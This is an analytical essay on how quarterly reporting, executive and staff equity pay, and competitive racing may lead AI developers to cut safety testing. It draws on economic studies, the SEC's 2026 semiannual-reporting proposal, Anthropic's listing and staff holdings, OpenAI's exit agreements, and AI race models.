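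Short-term targets make shareholders richer in Maeckle's model because he assumes that managers personally dislike causing emissions and would otherwise spend more on reducing them than shareholders want. The board uses the targets to limit this spending. The same could be true of an AI developer whose leaders worry more about catastrophe than its investors do. A quarterly target would then work as the investors intended, and the harm would be an externality rather than the result of the company misjudging its own interests.

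The extra injuries and emissions appeared when profit just met or narrowly beat a forecast. An externality alone does not explain this timing, because a company can in any year save money by polluting or hurrying its workers. The most plausible explanation is that the target creates a sudden need for money, and managers find it by making the cuts that hurt the company least. Safety is easy to cut when other people bear most of the harm and nobody is measuring it. Both conditions apply to testing at AI developers, although these studies include no comparable data on the AI industry.

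Scrutiny by investors can also protect safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. These companies invested more in safety and were more likely to write safety conditions into the chief executive's pay. The effect was stronger where unions were weak, which suggests that analysts partly substituted for union oversight. Analysts set the forecasts that tempt managers to cut safety, but they also ask about injuries on calls with management. Reducing their attention could therefore weaken both the pressure to cut safety and the scrutiny that protects it.

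### Are investors really short-sighted?

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, and Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubt that stock markets make companies neglect the future. If investors cared mainly about the next few quarters, they would not pay high prices for companies whose profits are many years away. And if American companies had underinvested for decades, as critics have claimed, their profits should have suffered by now.

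AI developers are a good example for the sceptics, because investors value them for profits expected well beyond the next quarter. After its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth roughly 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and at the end of November it was still worth about 15 times that revenue.

The economist Michael Jensen made an earlier version of this argument in 1986, using the biotechnology company Genentech as his example. Stein replied that high prices for start-ups show that investors can look far ahead when current profit is not very informative. He quoted a joke among analysts of young technology companies that they don't worry about current earnings "until they turn positive". The high prices are therefore not evidence that managers of mature companies are free of pressure.

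Jensen also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which seems odd if investors dislike long-term spending. Stein replied that short-termist managers approve only projects with very high returns. News that a project has cleared such a high bar is good news for investors, even while the company rejects many other projects that would have been worth doing. Surveys do find that companies demand higher returns on investments than their cost of capital would justify, according to *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming More Short-Term Oriented?*

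The sceptics argue persuasively that investors look far ahead, and owners of AI shares do seem to take the 2030s into account. But this doesn't refute the findings on injuries and pollution. Even a patient investor may be unable to see whether a company skipped a test, and patience doesn't make shareholders pay for harm to outsiders.

A share price that depends on distant profits can also put pressure on a developer's leaders. Such a price rests on expectations, and Anthropic's fell roughly 40% within two weeks of its listing. When slightly disappointing growth can lower the forecast for every later year, leaders have a strong reason to avoid it. In Stein's formula, *a* would be large for revenue growth even if it were close to zero for profit.

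### The proposal to make quarterly reports optional

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. Each company would make this choice every year on its annual report. The change would cover about 6,000 companies and end a requirement that dates from 1970. American companies filed half-yearly reports for 15 years before that, though with far less detail than the SEC now proposes. The European Union and Britain dropped compulsory quarterly reporting in the 2010s, and Japan followed in 2024.

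The SEC's main reasons for proposing optional semiannual reporting were to lower costs and give companies more freedom to choose what suits them. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* presents the proposal as part of an effort to persuade more companies to list their shares and stay listed. McGee, Gillison and Sen report in *SEC proposes allowing public companies to opt out of quarterly earnings reports* that JPMorgan Chase and other supporters argued that quarterly reports also encourage short-termism.

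The SEC's own economists were cautious about that last argument. They wrote that less frequent reports were unlikely to affect decisions meant to pay off in five or ten years, and that executive pay or companies' own profit forecasts might matter more. This matters for AI safety because some of its most important benefits could take that long to appear.

The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute objected strongly to half-yearly reporting, warning that it would widen gaps in information between investors and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). Large funds can buy satellite images or card-payment data to follow a company between reports, while small investors mostly can't. Research by Yong Yu shows that investors predict earnings better when companies report more often (McCombs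 School of Business, *What's the Frequency?*). Letting companies choose how often to report could also make their reports harder to compare (Persson, 2026, *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*).

The SEC received more than 200,000 comments on the proposal, 99% of them opposed, according to Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). Keep It Quarterly campaigns against the proposal and urges people to write in, so the comments are not a fair sample of investors' views. The group reported in August that the SEC was going ahead anyway. The SEC does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December 2026. If it adopts one by year-end, companies whose financial year ends in December could switch when they file their annual reports in early 2027, according to Debevoise's *Breaking the Quarterly Cycle* (2026).

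### What half-yearly reports would change for an AI developer

Half-yearly reports would make a short delay less noticeable. If a developer postpones a launch by six weeks, it loses 46% of the new model's sales in a 13-week quarter but only 23% in a half-year. There would also be fewer reporting dates on which a delay could cause managers to miss an earnings target. But each report would contain more news, and the SEC expects that share prices could move more sharply in response. A developer that was behind its forecast in May might then have even more reason to launch before the end of June.

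The largest developers would probably keep publishing quarterly figures. McGee and colleagues noted that the S&P 500 index has rules on quarterly reporting, which gives large companies a reason to continue. Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, expected many companies that switched to semiannual reporting to keep announcing their main results every quarter, at least at first, and thought smaller companies were more likely to stop. Adams, Lesmes and Medvinsky (2026), in *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework*, pointed out that loan agreements may also require quarterly accounts. A developer that still announced its revenue every quarter would face most of the same pressure to meet targets, with only somewhat less paperwork.

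However, the public could lose some of the detail, because a full quarterly report must describe material changes in the company's risks and legal proceedings, while an ordinary announcement of results need not. If a large developer learned in February that a new model exposed it to a serious risk it had not described before, the present rules would require it to include this in a report due by about 10 May. With half-yearly reports, the deadline would be about 9 August, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. Some major events would still require a separate report within days, but a gradual change in risk might not.

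State safety laws limit the loss, because California would still require developers to publish risk summaries whatever the SEC decides. But reports to investors cover matters that a safety assessment may leave out, such as lawsuits and gaps in insurance, and they reach people who can put pressure on managers. Congress required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. Citations and injuries at their mines then fell compared with other mines, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* The records were already public elsewhere, so the improvement seems to have come from putting them in front of investors. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the extra safety made mining less efficient.

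Stein's model suggests a different reform, making safety spending visible. If a developer reported it on a separate line, as companies already do with research and development, investors could tell a company that had spent more on testing from one that had earned less. The figure would need a strict definition, because companies could otherwise relabel ordinary engineering as safety. It would also leave out the revenue that a developer gives up by delaying a release, which may be the larger cost.

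Even listing a cost on a separate line of the income statement might not protect it from cuts. Stein described the chipmaker Analog Devices, which began to fund young technology companies in 1980. Until 1985, these companies' losses did not appear in its income statement. A change in accounting standards then forced Analog Devices to include the losses, which it listed separately. Its investment in the companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its spending on its own research continued to grow. This is a single company, and other things may have changed in those years, but managers may have worried about total profit even when investors could see what had reduced it.

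## Shares and options as pay for executives and staff

In Stein's model, managers neglect unseen safety work because they expect to sell some of their stock at today's price. How much they expect to sell depends largely on how the company pays them. If they expect to sell 20% of their stock instead of 10% in the earlier example, they require each dollar of testing to save $2.03 the next year instead of $1.50, so they skip all five sets of tests.

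Equity-based pay consists of shares, or of options to buy shares at a fixed price (the strike price). Employees usually have to wait for the shares or options to vest, or become theirs. Such pay can weaken safety when employees can sell soon, because they then have reason to focus on the near-term share price. Options can also encourage risk-taking, because the holder gains when the share price rises but loses nothing more once it has fallen below the strike price. A company can have either problem without the other, and the two need different remedies.

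### What chief executives do when their shares vest

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) measures how much of a chief executive's equity was due to vest in each quarter. Chief executives tend to sell part of what vests, to spread their risk or pay the tax on it. Boards mostly set vesting dates several years ahead, so the dates should have little to do with how the business is doing when they arrive. Comparing executives who sell shares with those who don't would show little, because bad news that only the executive knows could lead them both to sell shares and to cut investment.

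The data covered 26,724 quarters at American companies between 2006 and 2010. On average, $785,000 of the chief executive's equity vested in a quarter, although no equity vested in 62% of quarters. When the vesting amount was one standard deviation higher, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more stock, and spending on research, buildings and equipment grew more slowly, by 0.2% of total assets a year. That difference equals 11% of average investment and comes to $1.8 million a year for the median company.

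Chief executives also seem to have made sure that investors heard about the higher profit before the executives sold shares. Companies were more likely to issue an optimistic forecast in a quarter when a lot of equity vested, and chief executives' sales clustered just after such forecasts. Profits then tended to beat analysts' expectations, but only narrowly. Caskey and Ozel found more workplace injuries at companies that beat expectations by the same narrow margin. The two studies did not link their data, so they don't show that vesting causes injuries, but matching vesting dates to injury records would be a good test.

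The timing of equity awards probably doesn't explain the cuts. To make equity vest when good investments ran out, boards would have had to forecast a particular quarter years in advance, and the result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only awards made at least two years earlier. A reduction in waste probably doesn't explain the cuts either. If attention to the share price had made chief executives waste less money, other signs of efficiency should have improved too, but costs relative to sales and sales growth did not change. The link between vesting and cuts was also generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current profit, and under younger chief executives, who have longer careers to protect.

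These tests are indirect, because nobody could observe whether a particular project was worth funding. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledged that even when pay clearly caused such decisions, it is hard to show that they destroy long-run value. There is therefore stronger evidence that vesting dates affect investment than that the effect is short-termism. Still, safety testing is the kind of spending one would expect to be cut, because, like research, it lowers profit immediately and its benefits come later.

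### Why options make gambles attractive

Suppose a company's shares trade at about 100 and its chief executive has an option with a strike price of 100. The company can test a new model fully, after which the shares will be worth 110, or launch it at once. If it launches at once, there is a 20% chance that the model causes a serious accident and the shares fall to 30. Otherwise, they rise to 125.

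| Plan | Average value of a share | Average value of an option with strike 100 | Average value of an option with strike 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test fully: 110 for certain | 110 | 10 | 107 |
| Launch at once: 125 (80%) or 30 (20%) | 106 | 20 | 103 |

Suppose a chief executive holds an option to buy shares at 100. If the company tests before launching, the shares will be worth 110. If it launches at once, there is an 80% chance they will be worth 125 and a 20% chance that an accident will take them to 30, for an average of 106. Shareholders therefore do better with testing, by 4 on average. The option is worth 10 after testing but an average of 20 if the company launches at once, because it pays 25 if the launch goes well and nothing if there is an accident. The option holder loses no more if an accident takes the shares to 30 than if it takes them to 99.

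The last column, where the strike price is 3, matters for AI developers. There the option holder has almost as much to lose as a shareholder and also prefers the testing. In this example the preference switches at a strike price of 50. An old option on a company that has grown enormously therefore gives its holder much the same incentives as a share, while a new option, or one whose strike price is above the current share price, encourages gambling.

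Boards sometimes want options to encourage risk-taking, because a chief executive whose salary, reputation and most of their savings depend on one company may be more cautious than shareholders who own many. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame asked whether options also make products less safe. Gilroy (2015) reports in *Throwing caution to the wind* that the researchers followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2004 to 2011. They measured how much of each executive's pay came as options over two years and whether the company recalled a product in the following year. According to the NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, the sample covered food, drink and medical devices, and the recalls were those in the FDA's two more serious classes.

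Companies that paid more in options were more likely to have a product recall. Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay was associated with a 35% higher probability of one, according to press coverage quoted in the blog post *Stock options* (2016). The researchers attribute this to options leading chief executives to favour aggressiveness over thoroughness, which lets more mistakes through in design and production. However, companies trying to grow quickly may both pay in options and launch more products, and a company that looks hard for faults will also find more to recall.

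The link was weaker for chief executives who had been in the job longer, and almost absent for founders. That is mildly reassuring about AI, where founders run Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. But founders of medical device companies may behave differently from a founder who believes that a competitor will build a far more powerful technology if he waits.

### What Anthropic's staff own

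The best figures on staff equity at an AI developer come from Anthropic, which had to publish them to list its shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average strike price of $2.91, and other awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares. At the offering price of $83, the staff's combined stake was worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

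Individual holdings differ widely from the average. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that 96% of staff held more than $1 million and about 600 people held more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees held $1 million or more in vested equity. Both firms relied on models because the prospectus does not list ordinary employees' holdings.

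With an average strike price under 4% of the listing price, most of these options should not encourage gambling any more than shares would. Newer options could, because the company's share price had fallen well below $83 by the end of November. Someone holding an option with an $83 strike price would then have had little to lose from an accident and a lot to gain from a successful launch. Anthropic also pays staff in restricted stock units, which avoid this problem because they are promises of shares with no strike price.

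The time horizon is a greater concern. Anthropic's staff could sell some shares even before the listing. In 2025 the company let employees with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 it completed a tender offer, which lets staff of a private company sell shares to investors or back to the company. Shareholders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Anyone who waited seven months could have sold at more than three times that price.

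Employees usually have to wait three to six months after a listing to sell their shares. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and they may sell another 35% after it publishes its results for 2026, which will cover the quarter now ending. If Edmans and colleagues' findings carry over to AI developers, pressure for good news is likely this quarter, although most of the sellers don't decide when a model launches.

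Later sales mostly have to follow a plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many employees must wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. IT之家's *卖股票必须提前 30 天写书面计划* reports that staff can set up these plans only in five-day windows around quarterly results. An engineer who learns that a model has failed a safety test therefore can't rush to sell before the public finds out, and executives can discuss sensitive information more freely with staff. But the plans do little to make staff think longer term, because someone whose sale is due in two months still does better if the bad news takes three months to come out.

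Anthropic's seven founders cannot sell most of their stock for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. But they sold 23.6 million shares in the listing itself, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Those shares raised almost $2 billion but were only about 1.4% of the founders' holdings, which Financial Express listed from the prospectus. Each founder held between 241 and 245 million shares, including some options and other awards. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the listing price.

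Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropy. The prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, so nobody could enforce them. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion.

Founders who pledge to give their shares away might care more about the share price after making the pledge. A fifth billion dollars adds very little to a person's comfort, but a charity can do roughly as much good with it as with the fourth. The same applies to staff who give. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, Anthropic contributes three shares for each one pledged by employees hired before 17 May 2024, up to half of their vested shares, and one for one on up to a quarter for people hired later. For an early employee who takes part, each extra dollar on a pledged share means four dollars for charity. The pledges reduce the personal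 luxury that a rushed launch could buy, and some of the money may go to AI safety work, but donors still have a strong interest in the company's value.

### The revolt and the exit agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI staff were expecting to sell shares in a tender offer when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, which put the sale in doubt. Outside investors were pulling out of purchases from employees and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and nearly all of them threatened to leave. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. In February 2024, staff sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, almost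 three times its value a year earlier.

The employees clearly had a financial reason to want Altman back, but it is harder to say how much it mattered. The board had explained its decision poorly, many staff were loyal to Altman, and Microsoft's offer meant that employees risked little by threatening to leave. The episode is therefore better evidence of how much power staff have than of why they used it. Almost everyone signed the letter, so comparing signatories with the few who refused would reveal little about why people signed.

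Equity can also discourage staff from criticising their employer. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity that had already vested, and the agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed. Company documents also let OpenAI decide who could sell shares in tender offers. Staff of a private company have few other ways to sell, so excluding someone could make their shares almost useless for years.

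Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it.

These agreements could have harmed safety even if every employee had been perfectly patient. Outsiders often depend on staff to tell them when a developer has cut its testing short, and an employee who could lose most of their savings by speaking out has a strong reason to say nothing. California's SB 53 now protects some safety staff who report serious risks to the authorities, but it doesn't give every former employee a right to criticise the company in public.

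### Do employees with shares pull a company toward profit?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the OpenAI revolt to argue that AI companies with a public mission have guarded against the wrong people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies abandon social commitments under market pressure. In their account, the danger comes from shareholders. When a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable but more harmful, even small shareholders who dislike the harm sell, because each knows that their own decision won't change the outcome. Boards anticipate this and choose the harmful strategy themselves.

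OpenAI and Anthropic both limited shareholders' power over the board. But young companies rarely have enough cash to pay market salaries to scarce AI researchers, so both companies paid researchers in equity. This created what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", who are employees and suppliers such as Microsoft that would profit greatly from the company's growth and could severely damage it by leaving. Ordinary employees have reason to want a stable employer because they could lose their jobs if a risky decision failed, but AI researchers have less to fear because another developer would quickly hire them.

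The argument explains well why a board that no shareholder could remove still gave in within days, but it explains everyday decisions less well. A single researcher who skips a test barely changes the share price, so even a $44 million holding gives them little financial reason to skip it. Staff equity seems most dangerous when employees can act together and the stakes are obvious, as in November 2023, or when the few people who decide on launches hold it.

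The chapter's point about cash may also be dated, because the chapter appeared in 2025, when both companies were private. Anthropic has since raised about $79 billion by selling shares to the public, so it could pay more in cash, although its commitments to buy computing power are much larger than that.

Shares can also make people more careful. Edmans and colleagues note that equity a chief executive expects to hold for a long time may deter short-termism, and that chief executives' unvested equity, which averaged $5.7 million, limited how much damage it was worth doing for a quick gain. A researcher with $44 million in a single company should likewise fear an accident that could destroy it, because losing the first few million would hurt far more than gaining another $44 million would help.

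How much caution share-based pay encourages depends on when the harm would come. At the end of June, Anthropic expected to recognise the cost of its outstanding restricted stock units over an average of about 2.1 years. In the earlier example, the disaster comes after five years, by which time an employee could have sold most of the shares that had vested. Selling lets employees diversify their savings, which is sensible for them but leaves them with less to lose if the company has an accident.

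Some people have put safety ahead of their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement, although he said this put at risk equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, Nolan reported. He had warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. People who resign usually give up their unvested equity, so such departures are evidence that their concern is sincere.

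They don't show that the remaining staff will restrain the company. When the most worried people leave, those who remain are less worried on average. Fast hiring can have a similar effect. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four in five joined after it had become a valuable business. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. New recruits may care about safety just as much, but fewer of them had to accept an uncertain reward to work on it.

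### Changing how companies pay

Paying executives in shares instead of new options is the simplest way to discourage them from gambling, and many companies have already done this. Options fell from around half of American chief executives' pay in the early 2000s to perhaps 15% to 20% by 2015, according to Gilroy. Adam Wowak suggested that restricted stock gives a better balance, because its owner loses money when a risk goes wrong, but his study did not test this.

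Longer holding periods address short time horizons, and the evidence for them is fairly good. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal compared companies where shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. The two groups should be much alike, so later differences between them probably come from the proposals. According to a summary by Edmans and colleagues, the proposals improved long-run performance. Consistent with this, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner found that when a change in accounting rules led some companies to let options vest early, those companies invested less.

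But holding periods can backfire if executives lose their unvested shares when the board dismisses them. They may then chase quick results to keep their jobs, as in a theoretical model by Volker Laux. A company could avoid this by letting people keep earned shares after they leave while still making them wait to sell. Recruitment is a bigger obstacle for AI developers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers vesting periods much longer than three years unworkable because candidates would find the pay unattractive. This argument is more convincing for a junior engineer than for a founder worth $20 billion, who has far more say over launches.

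A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already given out. Since late 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover executives' bonuses that were based on accounts they later had to correct. This rule wouldn't cover a chief executive who cut safety tests and reported the resulting profit accurately, and it might even encourage such cuts. In a 2015 study, Lilian Chan and colleagues found that when companies voluntarily adopted clawbacks, managers manipulated the accounts less but did more to change the business itself, for instance by reducing research spending, to reach the profit they wanted.

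A clawback for safety would need its own trigger, such as proof that an executive had hidden a failed test, and would have to remain in force long enough for the failure to be discovered. A company that can take back vested equity on vague grounds can use that power against critics, a risk illustrated by OpenAI's exit agreements, so an outside body should decide when the trigger applies.

Companies can also tie pay directly to safety. Microsoft did this for cybersecurity after Chinese hackers broke into American officials' email accounts in 2023 and a government review board blamed the company's avoidable errors. In 2024 Microsoft said that a third of the individual part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity, and it added security to every employee's performance review. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller bonus that year and received $5.2 million,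 about half what he would otherwise have received. His total pay was still about $79 million, most of it in shares.

It is difficult for a bonus to compete with a large shareholding. Anthropic's chief financial officer received 14 million options in 2024 at a strike price of $1.30. A 1% fall from the $83 listing price would reduce their value by about $12 million. If a six-week delay could lower the share price by several percent, a safety bonus of a few million dollars would offset little of the loss for someone with a holding that large. The bonus could matter more to a manager who runs the tests and has a modest stake.

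Performance share units could tie more of an employee's pay to safety. The number of shares the employee receives after about three years depends on whether the company has met its goals, which could include avoiding AI accidents. But the company has to measure safety, and whoever measures it gains a lot of influence over pay. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recommends an outside referee like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect a majority of the board. Three years is also too short to account for dangers that may take a decade to appear.

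When pay depends on safety, the choice of measure matters as much as who judges the result. Staff paid for a low number of reported incidents would have a reason to look less carefully and to argue that borderline cases don't count. A better measure might be whether the company finished the tests it had set out in advance and fixed the problems that outside evaluators found. Staff could still meet this target by planning easy tests, so the evaluators would need to approve the plan too.

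Evidence that such bonuses work is limited. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor reported in 2019 that companies which tied executives' pay to social and environmental goals went on to pollute less, but emissions are much easier to measure than dangerous capabilities. Microsoft changed its bonuses while reorganising its security work under heavy government pressure, so its experience does not show whether the bonuses themselves made a difference. Boeing also gave safety and quality more weight in its bonuses after a panel blew out of one of its aircraft in 2024.

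In November 2026 the SEC proposed changing what listed companies must disclose about executives' pay. How much detail the final rule requires will matter for research on short-termism. Edmans and colleagues could work out when equity vested only because the SEC had required companies since 2006 to disclose each share and option award separately. With the same detail for AI developers, investors could check whether a launch came shortly before a large block of the chief executive's shares vested. They would still learn little about other staff, because the disclosures cover only a handful of top executives.

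## Competition between developers

A developer has reason to hurry if a rival is about to launch a comparable model, even if its own executives never sell a share. In the adoption condition, competition raises d, the revenue a company loses by waiting. Each company's loss depends on whether the other waits too. Economists study this with race models, in which rivals trade safety for speed because arriving first pays more.

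### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

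A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by 0.008. But the wins it would have had anyway, half of all cases, are now riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The team still gains overall, so it lowers its safety level, and its rival does the same. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal, and the chance of disaster is then 50%. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have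 won half the time, with no risk of disaster.

The table shows the chance of disaster for other cases with μ = 1, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Here n is the number of teams.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / (e·n) | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
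| Only their own, x | x / (e·n − e + 1) | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | lead over second team / e | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it worries less about making its own wins riskier. Lower enmity improves safety because losing to a rival is less bad for a team.

Suppose the teams can see that one leads by 0.3, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by going just below 0.2, and a 20% chance of success is better for it than losing. So the leader drops to 0.3, where the follower could overtake only by giving up safety altogether. A smaller lead would force the leader to drop further, so teams that know they are almost level take almost no precautions.

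Adding teams can make the race safer when μ is large, because winning then depends much more on skill than on skimping on safety. If μ is 4, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

For companies, e depends on how much the runner-up loses. Several AI developers earn billions of dollars at the same time, and customers can switch to a later model, which suggests that e is well below 1. Leaders who expect the first company to automate AI research to stay ahead permanently would put e much higher.

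### How much of the pressure comes from the contest?

A developer might rush because it is impatient, because others would bear part of the damage, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Slower progress gives safety research more time to build up knowledge before each new level of capability.

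Each developer tries to maximise

e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Π·p + B)

The first term is the probability that no catastrophe occurs, where H is the hazard that all the developers create together. The second discounts the payoff, where T is the number of months until the developer reaches the end of the period and r is its monthly discount rate. Π is a commercial prize, p is the developer's chance of winning it, and B is what the developer is worth without it. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much arriving early matters. (In these formulas e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and has nothing to do with enmity.)

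Gan then asks how much one more month of delay must reduce H before a developer accepts it. If one rule set the same pace for everyone, the industry would accept the month whenever it reduced H by at least r. A developer racing against N − 1 rivals demands much more:

r + (N − 1)·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π / (Π + N·B).

| Part | Formula | Size with three developers, per month |
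|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Shared hazard | (N − 1)·r | 0.50% |
| Contest | κ·(N − 1)·π | 7.5% |
| Total | | 8.3% |

The shared-hazard part arises because a catastrophe would destroy all three companies, but each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. This externality includes harm to the other developers but not to anyone else.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
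|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No shared-hazard problem | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone eliminates 91% of the extra risk that racing creates, but removing it after the shared-hazard problem has been fixed eliminates only 39%. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two problems make each other worse. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard responds three times as strongly to every reward for speed.

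These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Nobody has measured κ, so Gan chose the value that makes racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on research. The contest's share is therefore whatever discounting and shared hazard don't explain. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Below about 12%, discounting and shared hazard explain the 50% on their own, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for the model should be higher.

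The assumption about patience matters even more here. The developers in Gan's model discount the future by 3% a year, while the impatient company in the earlier example (β = 0.75) discounts it by about 2.4% a month. Three such companies would require a 7.2% cut in hazard for each month of delay even if they were not competing, which is close to the 8.3% that Gan attributes mostly to competition. Fast development is therefore poor evidence of whether impatience or competition is the cause. If developers are patient and competing, longer vesting periods or half-yearly reports will barely slow them.

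The model also suggests that developers would offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. If all three raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

### When rivals can watch each other

In both of these models, each company chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

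*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two companies that each decide when to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees the other's decision at once, the race ends at a predictable point, because a company that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each learns of the other's decision only after a delay, both may race until disaster. The same happens if each company thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

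Their second model, in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets companies slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger appears only when the leading company gets ahead of it. Pacing together pays at least as well as racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − g) · (α − β)

where λ is the rate at which racing would bring disaster, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both companies advance at top speed. (This β is the damage a rival's progress does to a company's profit and is unrelated to the discount factor.) Suppose profits would grow by 5% a year at top speed and safety research can keep up with 60% of it. Racing then adds two percentage points of growth, so pacing is worthwhile only if racing would carry a risk of disaster of at least about 2% a year.

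The companies always race when risk is low, and self-interest leads them to pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate risk they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research and a lower discount rate both make pacing easier to sustain. Short-termism can therefore harm safety in a second way, because an impatient company gives less weight to the future benefits of cooperation.

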